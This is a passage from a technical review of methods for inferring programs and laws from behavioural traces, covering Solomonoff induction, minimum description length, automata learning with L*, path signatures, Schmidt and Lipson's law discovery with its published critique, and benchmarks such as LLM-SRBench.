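If a learner gives probability p to what happens next, its loss at that step is −log<sub>2</sub> p, so a correct prediction made with probability one half adds one bit. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains that the total loss of the weighted vote exceeds that of any program in it by at most −log<sub>2</sub> of that program's weight. If the 40-bit formula is correct, the learner's total loss is therefore at most 40 bits more than the formula's, however long the record becomes. This guarantee covers only predictions. While the target stays at 20, the two tied formulas predict the same heat, so the learner can predict perfectly without ever determining whether the dial matters.

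Sterkenburg also doubts that the guarantee has much to do with simplicity. The guarantee holds because every program has some positive weight, and a different set of positive weights would give a similar guarantee with different constants. So the theorem doesn't show that short programs are more likely to be true. The shortest program also isn't necessarily a stable explanation. The forum post *What program structures enable efficient induction?* points out that when a new observation refutes the shortest program, the next shortest may look nothing like it.

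No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly. Sterkenburg shows why with a simple version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can build a box that runs the predictor and, at each step, outputs a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The box follows a program, but the predictor never learns to predict it. Therefore no computable learner can succeed on every computable pattern.

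### Paying for exceptions

Real traces contain noise, so a program that gets a few rows wrong may be better than one that reproduces every row. The minimum description length principle handles this by choosing the program that gives the shortest complete description of the data. In its simplest form, the description consists of the program and whatever else is needed to reconstruct the data from it.

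Suppose the 40-bit formula gets only 90 of the 100 actions right, because people sometimes turned the heater up by hand. The description must then include the ten exceptions. *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions* (2016) describes an efficient code for such a list, which gives the number of exceptions and then their positions. The number of exceptions takes about 7 bits, since it lies between 0 and 100. There are about 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> ways to choose ten steps from 100, so the positions take another 44 bits. Recording the actual actions at those ten steps takes 10 × 8 = 80 bits.

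| Program | Program length | Exceptions | Bits for exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of all actions | 800 | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Formula | 40 | 10 | 131 | 171 |
| Formula plus three symbols | 64 | 9 | 119 | 183 |
| Formula plus three better symbols | 64 | 6 | 85 | 149 |

Three more symbols are worth adding if they remove four exceptions, but not if they remove only one. The π-machine makes the same kind of trade-off, but here both parts are measured in bits.

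*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* calls the two-part version "crude" and explains why it needs refinement for practical use. With any version, someone has to decide how many bits each program takes, and that number depends on the language.

### How the language changes which program is short

The two tied rules for the heater take 40 bits each when the detectors supply g and r. If an added detector outputs the difference between the target and the room temperature as gap, the first rule shrinks to (* 0.5 gap), which has three symbols, while the second stays the same. If the added detector instead outputs how many degrees the room is below 20 as chill, the second rule becomes (* 0.5 chill).

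| Variables in the language | Half of target minus room | Half of 20 minus room |
|---|---|---|
| g, r | 40 bits | 40 bits |
| g, r, gap | 24 bits | 40 bits |
| g, r, chill | 40 bits | 24 bits |

A 16-bit difference means that Solomonoff's weights favour one rule by 2<sup>16</sup> (65,536) to one with the first detector, and the other rule by the same odds with the second. Both preferences come entirely from the choice of detectors, because the target never changed and so the trace contains no evidence for either.

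The standard answer to this problem is the invariance theorem. It applies to universal languages, which can express any computation. Let K<sub>A</sub>(x) be the length of the shortest program in language A that produces the data x. For any two universal languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for all x,

K<sub>A</sub>(x) ≤ K<sub>B</sub>(x) + c

This is because we can write an interpreter for B in A. Any program in B then works in A if the interpreter comes first, so c is the length of the interpreter.

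Given enough data, the theorem guarantees that the formula will be shorter than the table. If the interpreter takes 2,000 bits, a formula that takes 40 bits in B takes at most 2,040 in A. That bound doesn't guarantee that the formula is shorter than the 800-bit table, but after 1,000 steps the table has grown to 8,000 bits and the interpreter is still the same length. The theorem doesn't determine which of the two formulas is shorter, because neither grows as the trace gets longer. A constant of even 16 bits can reverse their order, and recording the heater for another year with the target at 20 won't change that.

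Sterkenburg makes the same distinction in general terms. For two fixed languages, the shortest program lengths per observation converge as the data grow. But for one given sequence, the difference can be "literally anything", depending on the languages chosen. A recorded trace is one such sequence. The theorem also doesn't apply to the language in Penkov and Ramamoorthy's experiments, which is not universal and can't express the thermostat's rule.

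Sterkenburg argues that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal for some choice of universal language. Describing a practical search as such an approximation therefore doesn't justify its particular set of functions or weights, and a researcher has to argue for those from what is known about the system.

### Outputs, algorithms and mechanisms

Whether a trace is enough evidence also depends on what one wants to recover. For example, a box that takes a whole number n and returns the sum of the numbers from 1 to n could contain a program that adds the numbers in a loop or one that calculates n(n + 1)/2. These programs are behaviourally equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every input, but they use different algorithms.

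If the box displays 1, 3, 6 and 10 before the answer, 15, the loop seems the better explanation. But the box might calculate the answer from the formula and run a separate counter for the display. To find out, someone has to change the running total halfway through and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the total is part of the mechanism that produces the answer.

| Target | What the program has to match | Evidence needed |
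|---|---|---|
| Same outputs | The output for every input | Outputs across the whole range of inputs |
| Same algorithm | The intermediate steps as well | A record of those steps |
| Same causal mechanism | What happens when someone changes a variable or a component | Interventions on it |

The π-machine's loss measures only whether a program gives the recorded actions in the recorded states, which is less than even the first target requires. Yet Penkov and Ramamoorthy want a program to show what the system would do "if a certain variable were changed or removed".

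An intervention can change something inside the system, such as the running total, and researchers do this in neural networks by replacing components with programs. But intervening on an input can be enough to show that a program has the causes wrong even though it fits the trace well.

### Two programs for one game of Pong

Here is a made-up trace of Pong, with the heights of the ball and the two paddles. The opponent is good enough to keep its paddle exactly level with the ball. The agent moves its paddle up by one with move(1) and down by one with move(−1).

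| Step | Ball | Opponent | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | move(1) |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 5 | move(1) |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 6 | move(1) |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | move(0) |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | move(−1) |

Two programs reproduce the actions perfectly:

```
(move (- ball agent))
(move (- opponent agent))
```

The first describes a player that follows the ball, and the second a player that copies its opponent. Both have a loss of zero and a complexity of 12 on the π-machine's scale. They also have the same number of symbols, so Solomonoff's weights and the minimum description length principle can't separate them either.

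The π-machine's search can't distinguish between the two variables, because they have the same gradient and are equally close in the KD-tree. The result would depend on which variable the search started with, or on the order in which the tree stored them. A thousand more steps wouldn't help if the opponent stayed level with the ball.

Suppose an experimenter freezes the game at step 2, moves the opponent's paddle down to 4, and leaves the ball at 6 and the agent at 5. The first program gives 6 − 5 = 1, so the agent should move up. The second gives 4 − 5 = −1, so it should move down. A player that gives equal weight to the ball and the opponent, which also fits the trace, should stay still.

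An ordinary recording can sometimes provide this evidence, for example if the opponent falls behind the ball. But the opponent might fall behind only when the ball is fast, and the agent might also play differently against fast balls. The recording would then mix the effects of the opponent's position and the ball's speed. An experimenter avoids this by choosing the opponent's position independently of everything else in the game. The problem matters in practice because researchers have found trained Pong agents that rely on the opponent's paddle.

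A single intervention still tests only one state. If the agent moves up, it didn't copy the opponent in that state, but it might do so in others. Such a state also might never have come up in training, and a trained network can behave oddly in unfamiliar states. To find out which variable the agent relies on in general, the experimenter has to vary the positions over the range of interest.

### Asking the black box questions

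Computer scientists have studied how to choose such experiments systematically, at least for devices with a finite number of internal states. In model learning, an algorithm gives a device inputs and uses its responses to work out a diagram of its states. Penkov and Ramamoorthy cite Frits Vaandrager's 2017 article on model learning when they describe how people reverse-engineer devices. Unlike a model-learning algorithm, the π-machine has to use the trace it is given.

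Vaandrager's account starts from an algorithm called L*. Angluin (1987), in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*, showed that a learner can identify a finite-state machine exactly if a teacher answers two kinds of question:

- A membership query asks how the machine responds to a particular sequence of inputs.
- An equivalence query asks whether a proposed diagram is correct. If it isn't, the teacher provides a counterexample, which is a sequence of inputs on which the diagram and the machine disagree.

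Take a lamp with one button that is on at the start and after every third press. L* asks what the lamp does after zero, one and two presses, and learns that it is on, off and off. It has no evidence yet that one press and two presses lead to different states, so it proposes a diagram with two states, in which the first press turns the lamp off for good. The teacher answers with a counterexample: after three presses, the lamp is on. L* uses this to find a test that separates the two states it had merged, namely pressing the button once more. It adds the test to its table:

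| Presses so far | Lamp now | Lamp after one more press |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | on | off |
| 1 | off | off |
| 2 | off | on |
| 3 | on | off |

The rows for zero and three presses are the same, so L* treats the third press as returning the lamp to its first state. The rows for zero, one and two presses all differ, so the new diagram has three states, and the teacher confirms that it is correct.

L* relies on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) summarises. Two histories count as the same state if every continuation gives the same result after both, and this uniquely determines the smallest possible state diagram. According to the lecture notes *DFA learning*, the number of questions L* needs grows only polynomially with the number of states in this diagram and the length of the counterexamples.

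Nobody can answer an equivalence query about a real black box. Edward Moore had already shown that membership queries alone can't identify a machine in finite time, as *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023) recounts. The lamp could pass any number of tests and still have a fault that only appears on the next press. In practice, experimenters replace the equivalence query with many tests.

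If we know the maximum number of states the box can have, a finite set of tests is enough to check the diagram, but that set can be very large. For a box with ten buttons and up to five more states than the current diagram, the tests may have to include all 100,000 possible sequences of five presses. Random testing can use fewer tests but gives a weaker result. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1987) compares equivalence queries with this kind of sampling. If a diagram is wrong on more than 1% of input sequences, the chance that it passes 459 independent random tests is below 1%. This holds only when the error rate is measured on sequences drawn in the same way as the tests.

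Despite these limits, the approach works on real devices. Chalupar and colleagues built a Lego robot to press the buttons on a card reader for internet banking. Their four-state diagram revealed a security flaw, and the diagram of a newer version of the reader showed that the manufacturer had fixed it. According to *Learnlib 10 Years Later* (2025), a paper on a widely used software library, work in this field still usually follows Angluin's framework.

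L* recovers a system's input-output behavior, but not the algorithm that produces it. A lamp that counts to six internally and lights up at zero and three gives the same three-state diagram as one that counts to three. L* also needs a finite set of inputs and a way to return the system to its starting state before each question. This is usually possible with a game emulator, but not with a person who has just learned from the previous question.

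### What many traces can fix

A learner who can't choose each input may still have traces from many starting states. Ghanem and Finkbeiner use a theorem from stochastic analysis to work out how much the learner could infer from these traces. If the starting state is random, running a program produces a probability distribution over traces. They argue that this distribution determines the program "up to behavioral equivalence", and that a mathematical summary called the path signature can capture the distribution.

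To calculate a signature, one treats the trace as a path through space, where each variable is a coordinate. The first level of the signature records the total change in each coordinate. The second records the order of the changes. For two coordinates x and y, one of its terms is

∫∫<sub>s&lt;t</sub> dx<sub>s</sub> dy<sub>t</sub>

which multiplies each small change in x by every later change in y and adds up the results. A path that goes one unit right and then one unit up has a value of 1. A path that goes up first and then right has a value of 0, even though it ends in the same place. Higher levels do the same for longer sequences of changes. The complete signature determines the path, except that it ignores any stretch where the path goes forward and then straight back. Ghanem and Finkbeiner avoid this by adding a marker that changes with time, so a step back no longer cancels the step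 before it.

The next step is to average the signatures over all the runs of a program. A theorem by Chevyrev and Lyons shows that for traces of limited length, the average signature identifies the distribution of traces. With enough runs, the average therefore contains everything that traces could reveal about the program.

In their experiments, Ghanem and Finkbeiner stop at the second level and use at most eight traces per program, so the theorem doesn't guarantee their results. Even where it applies, the theorem doesn't identify a unique program, because in their version of the robot language Karel, a command S and the loop REPEAT 1 (S) leave identical traces.

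Traces are also limited when the starting states don't cover all possibilities. If the opponent's paddle is level with the ball at the start of every game and stays there, the two Pong programs produce the same distribution of traces. Their average signatures would be the same even after a million games, although the programs are not behaviourally equivalent. More games make the estimate of the distribution more precise but don't add the missing states.

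### Keeping several programs

If the evidence fits several programs, one option is to keep them all. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) traces this idea to Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation consistent with the observations, and combines it with a preference for simple explanations. In Bayesian terms, the result is a posterior distribution in which each program's probability is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it assigns to the data.

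Suppose the two short programs are the only candidates for the Pong trace, and each has a prior probability of one half. Both fit the trace perfectly, so their posterior probabilities are also one half. They predict the same action as long as the opponent is level with the ball. If the experimenter lowers the opponent's paddle, they predict opposite actions, each with probability one half. The posterior therefore identifies a useful experiment, which a single best program would not. If the agent moves up when the paddle is lowered, the probability of the second program falls to zero.

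*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk et al., 2026) applies this idea to scientific simulators hundreds of lines long. Its method, ModelSMC, keeps a population of weighted programs. In each round, it may copy programs with high weights and drop those with low ones. A language model then rewrites some of the programs, and ModelSMC calculates new weights from how probable each program makes the data. This calculation averages over the possible values of a program's constants instead of using only the best ones, so a program that fits only with finely tuned constants gets a lower weight.

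In one experiment, Wahl and colleagues started from the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a standard model of how neurons fire, and looked for additional ion channels that would explain ten recordings of real neurons. Models with a slow potassium current called the M-type came first in nine of ten runs. Several of the good models also had a second channel, but the recordings did not determine which one. If the search had returned only its best program, the result would have included a specific combination of channels without showing that others were about as good.

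In another experiment, they removed the mechanism for the hormone aldosterone from a kidney model and asked ModelSMC to replace it. The data covered four diets, with only five measurement times for each. In every run, nearly all the weight went to a narrow family of mechanisms similar to the original. Wahl and colleagues conclude that the data were sufficient to rule out broad classes of alternatives, but those alternatives may instead have had little weight because the language model rarely proposed them. The prior in ModelSMC comes from the programs that a language model tends to write, and the original mechanism was published in 2022. Wahl and colleagues also say that what the language model can propose limits what the method can discover.

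The posterior therefore depends on the prior, just as description length depends on the language. If a detector for Pong supplied the difference between the ball and the agent as a single variable, the first program would be 16 bits shorter. Under Solomonoff's prior, the odds in its favor would rise from 1:1 to 65,536:1 without any new observation. Someone who read only the posterior would think the first program was almost certainly right, although the trace can't determine that.

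Keeping a population of programs also didn't improve the fit. Wahl and colleagues compared ModelSMC with a version that revises one program at a time. The simpler version had the better median score on all three tasks, though they describe overall performance as comparable. A population is harder to read than a single program. The ten neuron runs produced 1,445 candidates, which Wahl and colleagues used a language model to help sort into eleven types before comparing their weights.

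## Tests where the right answer is known

Nobody can look up the right program for a real black box, so researchers also test their methods on data from systems whose laws or programs they already know. Such tests are much older than the π-machine. *An algorithm for discovering Lagrangians automatically from data* (2015) recounts that Langley's BACON system rediscovered the ideal gas law, Ohm's law and Coulomb's law from experimental data. Džeroski and Todorovski's LAGRANGE system then searched for differential equations, which describe how quantities change over time.

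A method can pass such a test because it extracted the law from the data, or because the people who set it up had already built most of the law into the variables, the functions or the scoring rule. Usually both are true to some degree, so judging the result requires checking how much of the law they supplied as well as whether the search succeeded.

### Laws of motion and conserved quantities

In suitable units, a mass on a spring can have position x = cos t and velocity v = −sin t, so its acceleration is a = −cos t.

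| Time t | x | v | a | x² + v² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | −0.479 | −0.878 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.540 | −0.841 | −0.540 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.416 | −0.909 | 0.416 | 1 |

Two short formulas fit this trace. The first, a = −x, is a law of motion. Anyone who knows the starting position and velocity can use it to calculate the rest of the trace. The second, x² + v² = 1, gives a conserved quantity, the kind of invariant physicists usually look for. Here this quantity equals twice the energy of the mass and spring.

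The law a = −x implies that x² + v² is constant, because its rate of change is 2xv + 2va, and substituting −x for a gives 2xv − 2vx = 0. The invariant doesn't imply the law, since a mass held still at x = 1 also keeps x² + v² at 1 but doesn't obey a = −x. If the mass instead starts at rest at x = 2, the law stays the same, but the conserved quantity changes from 1 to 4.

### Scoring a candidate invariant

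Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, searched mainly for invariants using symbolic regression, which evolves formulas by combining and mutating earlier ones. A search that rewarded only constancy would first find some of the many formulas that stay constant without describing anything. For example, sin²x + cos²x equals 1 for any data, and 4.56 + 1/(100 + x²) hardly changes when x is small.

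Schmidt and Lipson instead scored a formula by how well it predicts the way two variables change relative to each other. For the mass on a spring, the calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the ratio Δx/Δv from the data. At t = 1, x changes at a rate of −0.841 and v at a rate of −0.540, so the ratio is 1.56.
2. Calculate the same ratio from the candidate f(x, v). If f stays constant, a small change in x must cancel the effect of a small change in v. The ratio is therefore −f<sub>v</sub>/f<sub>x</sub>, where f<sub>x</sub> and f<sub>v</sub> are the rates at which f changes with each variable. For x² + v² this is −v/x, which is also 1.56.
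3. Take log(1 + |difference|) at each time, average these values and put a minus sign in front. A perfect formula scores 0.

The logarithm limits the influence of moments when v hardly changes and the ratio becomes enormous. Here are the scores of four candidates over three rows of the trace:

| Candidate | Ratio at t = 0.5 | Ratio at t = 1 | Ratio at t = 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured ratio | 0.55 | 1.56 | −2.19 | |
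| x² + v² | 0.55 | 1.56 | −2.19 | 0 |
| x² + 2v² | 1.09 | 3.11 | −4.37 | −0.84 |
| x + v | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.00 |
| x² − v² | −0.55 | −1.56 | 2.19 | −1.28 |

The formula sin²x + cos²x now fails, because both of its rates of change are zero and it predicts no ratio.

The values in the last row are the right size but have the wrong signs. Schmidt and Lipson print the predicted ratio without the minus sign, and say that one may flip the sign of the measured ratio or ignore signs altogether. With the opposite sign, x² − v² gets the perfect score. It equals cos 2t, so it isn't constant, but it is proportional to the system's Lagrangian (kinetic minus potential energy), from which physicists can derive the equations of motion. So the choice of sign affects which kind of law the search finds.

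### What Schmidt and Lipson recovered

They tested the method on equipment from undergraduate physics courses: one or two masses on an air track with springs, a pendulum, and a double pendulum, which has a second pendulum hanging from the first and can move chaotically. Motion-tracking software recorded the positions, from which they calculated velocities and accelerations.

The variables they supplied largely determined the kind of law they found. For the pendulum, positions alone led to the equation of the circle on which the weight moves. Adding velocities led to the conservation of energy, and adding accelerations led to the law of motion. For a simulated oscillator, their results include both a law of motion, a − 0.1v + 3x, and a conserved energy, x² + 0.3v². Without the small term in v, the law of motion would be a = −3x, which conserves x² + v²/3, so the two results nearly agree.

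Each search returned about ten equations of different lengths, and Schmidt and Lipson picked the final one by hand. They looked for the point where a slightly longer equation was suddenly much more accurate, and in all their experiments the equation at that point was an exact law. The search took 30 to 40 hours on 32 processor cores for the double pendulum. Starting it from terms in the equations of simpler systems reduced this to seven or eight hours.

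The range of the data also mattered. When the recording of the double pendulum contained only fast, chaotic motion, the search settled on conservation of angular momentum, a simpler equation that is only approximately true because it neglects gravity. When the recording contained only slow swings, the search found approximations that hold for small angles. It found the exact energy law when Schmidt and Lipson combined the two recordings. Someone who didn't know the answer could have accepted the approximate laws, since each fitted the motion it came from.

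The list of available functions mattered less than one might expect. When the researchers removed cosine, the search used sin(θ + π/2), which equals cos θ. When they removed sine as well, the pendulum's invariant became ω² + k<sub>1</sub>θ² − k<sub>2</sub>θ⁴, where θ is the angle and ω the angular velocity. This expression replaces the cosine with the first terms of its Taylor series. It is accurate for moderate swings, but a reader would not easily recognise the cosine in it.

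The equations also contained coefficients whose physical meaning was unclear. To interpret them, Schmidt and Lipson simulated 100 double pendulums with random masses and arm lengths, fitted the coefficients to each one, and ran a second search for formulas linking the coefficients to the masses and lengths. One constant remained in these formulas, 19.6, which is twice the acceleration due to gravity, a quantity they hadn't varied. This procedure changes the system and checks what happens to the equation, so it is closer to an intervention than a longer recording of one pendulum would be.

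### Did the score already contain physics?

Schmidt and Lipson wrote that their algorithm found these laws "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry". *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023), a review of the field, repeats the claim. Hillar and Sommer argue in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2012) that the claim appears to be false.

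They begin with an error in the published method. For systems with more than two variables, Schmidt and Lipson give a more complicated formula, which puts the measured ratio into the calculation of the predicted one. Applied to x and v, it divides

f<sub>v</sub> + f<sub>x</sub> · (dx/dv)  by  f<sub>x</sub> + f<sub>v</sub> · (dv/dx)

The first expression is always dx/dv times the second, so dividing them returns the measured ratio. For the worthless candidate x + v at t = 1, both rates of change are 1, and the formula gives (1 + 1.557)/(1 + 0.642) = 1.557, exactly the measured value. The printed rule therefore doesn't distinguish good formulas from bad ones. Schmidt and Lipson had checked it on the double pendulum's energy and taken the agreement as confirmation, but any formula would have agreed. Hillar and Sommer calculated the score on the published recording of a real oscillator and found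 it flat, as expected from the algebra.

Since the search did find correct laws, they conclude that it probably used something closer to the simple two-variable rule. They then show how that rule relates to mechanics. When the pair consists of a position x and its velocity v, a perfect score requires

v f<sub>x</sub> + a f<sub>v</sub> = 0

This follows from Hamilton's equations, which describe motion in terms of a system's energy. With the opposite sign and a simple form of kinetic energy, the condition becomes Newton's second law for a force derived from a potential. The double pendulum's kinetic energy does not have that form, which Hillar and Sommer suggest is why the search found its energy but not its Lagrangian.

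For a single mass on a spring, this objection seems too strong. By the chain rule, v f<sub>x</sub> + a f<sub>v</sub> is the rate at which f changes over time, so the condition only requires f to stay constant. The same requirement would apply to an invariant in biology or economics. The objection is more convincing for larger systems. If two free masses are joined by a spring and the rule has to hold separately for each position and its own velocity, total energy satisfies it but total momentum doesn't, even though both are conserved. A rule of this kind favours energy over other conserved quantities, and that preference doesn't come from the data.

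The rule also scores any function of the energy, such as (x² + v²)³, as highly as the energy itself, so only simplicity can decide between them. Hillar and Sommer suppose that the search returned the energy itself because it limited formula size. They recommend including Hamilton's equations explicitly in the score, which gives a unique answer. On the recorded oscillator, this score was highest for ½v² + 3x², which has the right form.

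Hillar and Sommer (2009) first raised the objection in *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, and Schmidt wrote a rebuttal that year. *Science*, which had published the original paper, rejected Hillar and Sommer's comment. The dispute is about where the laws came from, but both sides accept that the search recovered correct ones from real recordings.

### The π-machine's pendulum and oscillator

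Penkov and Ramamoorthy repeated the tests on the pendulum and the single oscillator and claimed that the π-machine discovers laws "in the same sense", with far less computation. But the action they recorded is the acceleration, which makes the task different. The search can only return a law of motion, not a conserved quantity such as x² + v², because a conserved quantity does not predict the action.

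They simulated each system for one second and recorded it at 100 Hz, which gives 100 steps. They write the dynamics as a = k<sub>1</sub>x + k<sub>2</sub>v. As a program, that is:

```
(accel (+ (* k1 x) (* k2 v)))
```

The π-machine found the right program for the pendulum in 18 iterations and for the oscillator in 146. An iteration took 0.6 seconds on average, so the searches took roughly 11 and 88 seconds on one desktop processor. Schmidt and Lipson needed about 15 and 10 minutes on 32 cores for the same two kinds of system, but their task was much harder because they worked with noisy recordings and allowed formulas of up to 128 operations, including sines and cosines.

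This shows that the π-machine can build a two-term program and tune its constants without being told the form in advance. Any useful method must be able to do this, but the test was easy because, with constant scale factors, the roughly 17,000 possible programs of depth two all reduce to a weighted sum of x and v, perhaps with a constant added.

Ordinary linear regression fits such sums directly, so it would solve the problem without any search. For the oscillator in the table above, two rows are enough. At the start, x is 1, v is 0 and a is −1, so k<sub>1</sub> must be −1. A quarter of a cycle later, x is 0, v is −1 and a is 0, so k<sub>2</sub> must be 0.

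The number of iterations isn't a good measure of difficulty either. The oscillator took eight times as many as the pendulum, although both laws have the same form. The difference may come from the size of the constants or from the random starting values.

The acceleration of a real pendulum depends on the sine of its angle, but the π-machine had no sine function. A weighted sum can replace the sine only when the angle is small. The error is about 0.5% at 10 degrees, but at 60 degrees the sum overstates the acceleration by 21%. Penkov and Ramamoorthy's equation for the dynamics is already linear, so their simulated pendulum seems to have had this simplification built in. Their two papers also describe its variables differently: one uses an angle and angular velocity, and the workshop version uses a linear position and velocity. If they had simulated a pendulum with large swings, the π-machine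 could have returned only a linear approximation. When Schmidt and Lipson's search had no sine or cosine, it still found a curve because it could multiply variables together.

The π-machine also received the position and velocity as ready-made variables. The 2023 review lists finding such variables in raw data as a challenge for the field. For a pendulum, this means recognising that one angle and its rate of change are enough to describe the motion. Physicists identified the right variables for textbook systems long ago, but finding them may be most of the work for a new black box.

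### Recovering programs from their traces

A law of motion is a very simple program, without loops or conditions. To test recovery on more complex code, Ghanem and Finkbeiner generated traces from programs in three small languages. The first is the robot language Karel. Programs in the second move a cursor along a list and insert, delete, swap or change its items. Programs in the third, RASP, describe sequence calculations that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can perform.

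They didn't run a new search for each trace. Instead, they trained a neural network on many programs with known code, so that it could write the code for a new set of traces directly. The network has three parts. The first turns each state into a list of numbers, the second (the trace encoder) summarises the whole trace, and the third writes the program one symbol at a time. The aim of the experiment was to compare four versions of the trace encoder:

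- An LSTM reads the states in order and updates a memory after each one.
- A transformer encoder compares every state with every other.
- A Fourier encoder describes the trace as a sum of waves and keeps the nine slowest.
- The log-signature encoder uses a compact form of the path signature.

The Karel and list-language experiments used 100,000 training examples and 2,500 test programs with six traces each. The RASP experiment used 5,816 programs for training and 2,500 for testing, with eight traces each. None of the RASP test programs computed the same function as a training program.

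Ghanem and Finkbeiner repeated the comparison with four amounts of training data in each language, and the log-signature encoder was the most accurate in 11 of the 12 cases. Its advantage was largest when data were scarce. With a quarter of the Karel examples, it was nearly three times as accurate as the best alternative, and the LSTM and the transformer had barely learned the task. With all the Karel examples, the LSTM and the transformer were both more accurate than it was. At every amount of data, the Fourier encoder ranked second on RASP and last on the list language.

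The order of changes was essential. When the log-signature encoder recorded only the total change in each coordinate, it solved almost none of the Karel and RASP problems. Adding a third level, which covers sequences of three changes, did not consistently improve the results.

The comparison between encoders is convincing, but the accuracy figures are somewhat too high for every encoder. For each training run, Ghanem and Finkbeiner report the best result on the test programs at any point during 100 passes through the data, instead of choosing the stopping point without looking at the test results.

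More importantly, they count a program as correct if it reproduces the traces the network has just read, and they don't run it from new starting states. They know the original programs, so they could have generated as many new traces as they liked and checked whether the written program still agreed with the original. Without this check, high accuracy shows that the network writes programs that fit their traces, but not that these programs behave the same as the originals from every starting state.

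### Programs shorter than the originals

The network often wrote a program that was shorter than the original and still reproduced all its traces. Ghanem and Finkbeiner used this to look for unnecessary code in the training programs. Every five passes through the data, they had the network rewrite the training programs and replaced each old version if the new one was valid and shorter.

The original programs had little to remove. In the Karel and list test sets, a simple search for local edits shortened about a quarter of the programs, but removed only around 5% of the code. Ghanem and Finkbeiner therefore padded half of the programs with code that had no effect, such as a loop that runs once or an if-statement whose two branches are the same. The padding made up about 20% of all the code. The results on the padded programs were as follows:

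| Encoder | Karel: code removed | List: code removed | RASP: code removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 21.1% | 22.4% | 13.4% |
| Transformer | 20.9% | 22.6% | 18.3% |
| Fourier | 18.4% | 18.2% | 18.6% |
| Log-signature | 21.1% | 22.7% | 19.8% |

All the encoders except the Fourier encoder did about equally well on Karel and the list language, so the shortening doesn't depend on path signatures. Most of the removed code was probably padding, so the shortening isn't evidence that people write wasteful programs. The method could still be useful, because a shorter program is usually easier to read and nobody has to write simplification rules for the language.

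A shorter program can also be wrong. Suppose a Karel program tells the robot to move if the square in front of it is clear. If that square is clear in all the recorded starting states, the single command "move" leaves the same traces, but the two programs behave differently when the robot faces a wall. With the log-signature encoder, the method shortened 58.6% of the Karel programs, although only half of them contained padding. Some of the unpadded programs it shortened will have had redundant code of their own, but there is no way to tell from the traces how many lost a condition they needed.

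### Equations that models may have memorised

Language models create a new problem for these tests because their training data includes the textbooks that most test equations come from. Given variables named mass, velocity and energy, a model can write down the formula for kinetic energy without using the test data. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found signs of this on 100 physics equations commonly used for testing. The error of a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, which suggests that it was reproducing memorized formulas. It got many more formulas wrong on their new problems.

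Shojaee and colleagues built a benchmark of 239 problems in two parts. The first part has 111 problems made by rearranging known equations. For example, the formula for the energy of a spring, E = ½kx², would become x = √(2E/k), with the displacement x as the unknown. They used a computer algebra program to solve each equation for its new unknown, and removed problems that a language model could solve without the data.

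The other 128 problems combine familiar terms with invented ones. The rate of a chemical reaction might include a standard term such as −kA, where A is a concentration, and an unusual one such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴). The language model GPT-4o proposed the terms and judged whether the combination was new. A numerical solver then checked that the equation had a solution, and two experts reviewed the results.

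Shojaee and colleagues scored the form of an equation separately from its fit. GPT-4o judged whether the proposed equation had the same form as the true one, ignoring the values of the constants. Its judgements agreed with human reviewers' in 94.6% of 130 sampled cases. They tested several equation-discovery methods with three language models, allowing 1,000 model calls per problem. The highest share of correct forms was 31.5% on the rearranged equations and 28.1% on those with invented terms.

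Without any data, GPT-4o-mini still found the right form for 8 of the 111 rearranged equations (7.2%). The benchmark therefore makes recitation much less useful but doesn't eliminate it. For 5 of the 36 chemistry problems, the same model proposed an equation that stayed within 10% of every test value. None of the five had the right form, so a close fit didn't show that an equation was the right explanation.

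These results date from early 2025 and used GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, all far weaker than the models of 2026, so they are a baseline for that period and weak evidence of what current systems can do. Researchers still use LLM-SRBench, for example in *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026), which trains a language model to propose equations. AgenticEvolve's much higher success rate is not directly comparable with 31.5%, because the problems, the models and the definition of success all differed. A high score on LLM-SRBench would also need checking, because its problems have been public since 2025 and newer models may have seen them in training.

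## Programs that predict how an environment changes

With a game or a simulator, researchers can easily check a program on situations that were not in its traces, because they can produce as many new ones as they like. They have mostly done this with programs that take a state and an action and give the next state, whereas a π-machine program gives the action in each recorded state. Researchers call a program that predicts the next state a world model, and it replaces the function δ of a transition system. For the heater, a world model would be the rule that the next room temperature is r plus the heat supplied. A world model can run without the real environment by using each predicted state as the start of the next prediction.

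A world model takes the action as an input, so it also predicts the results of actions that nobody took in the recording. Many tests don't check these predictions about interventions, because they only compare the model with further recordings of the same player.

### Inventing a hidden counter

In *Combining Functional and Automata Synthesis to Discover Causal Reactive Programs*, Das, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2023) inferred the rules of small grid games from recordings of the screen and the player's clicks and key presses. They designed a language for this, called Autumn. An Autumn program consists mostly of clauses that name an event and the changes it triggers, which is why they describe the programs as reactive and causal.

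In one of their games, Mario collects coins and fires a bullet when the player clicks, but each bullet costs a coin. The rule looks roughly like this:

```
on clicked and coins > 0
    coins = coins - 1
    add a bullet at Mario's position
```

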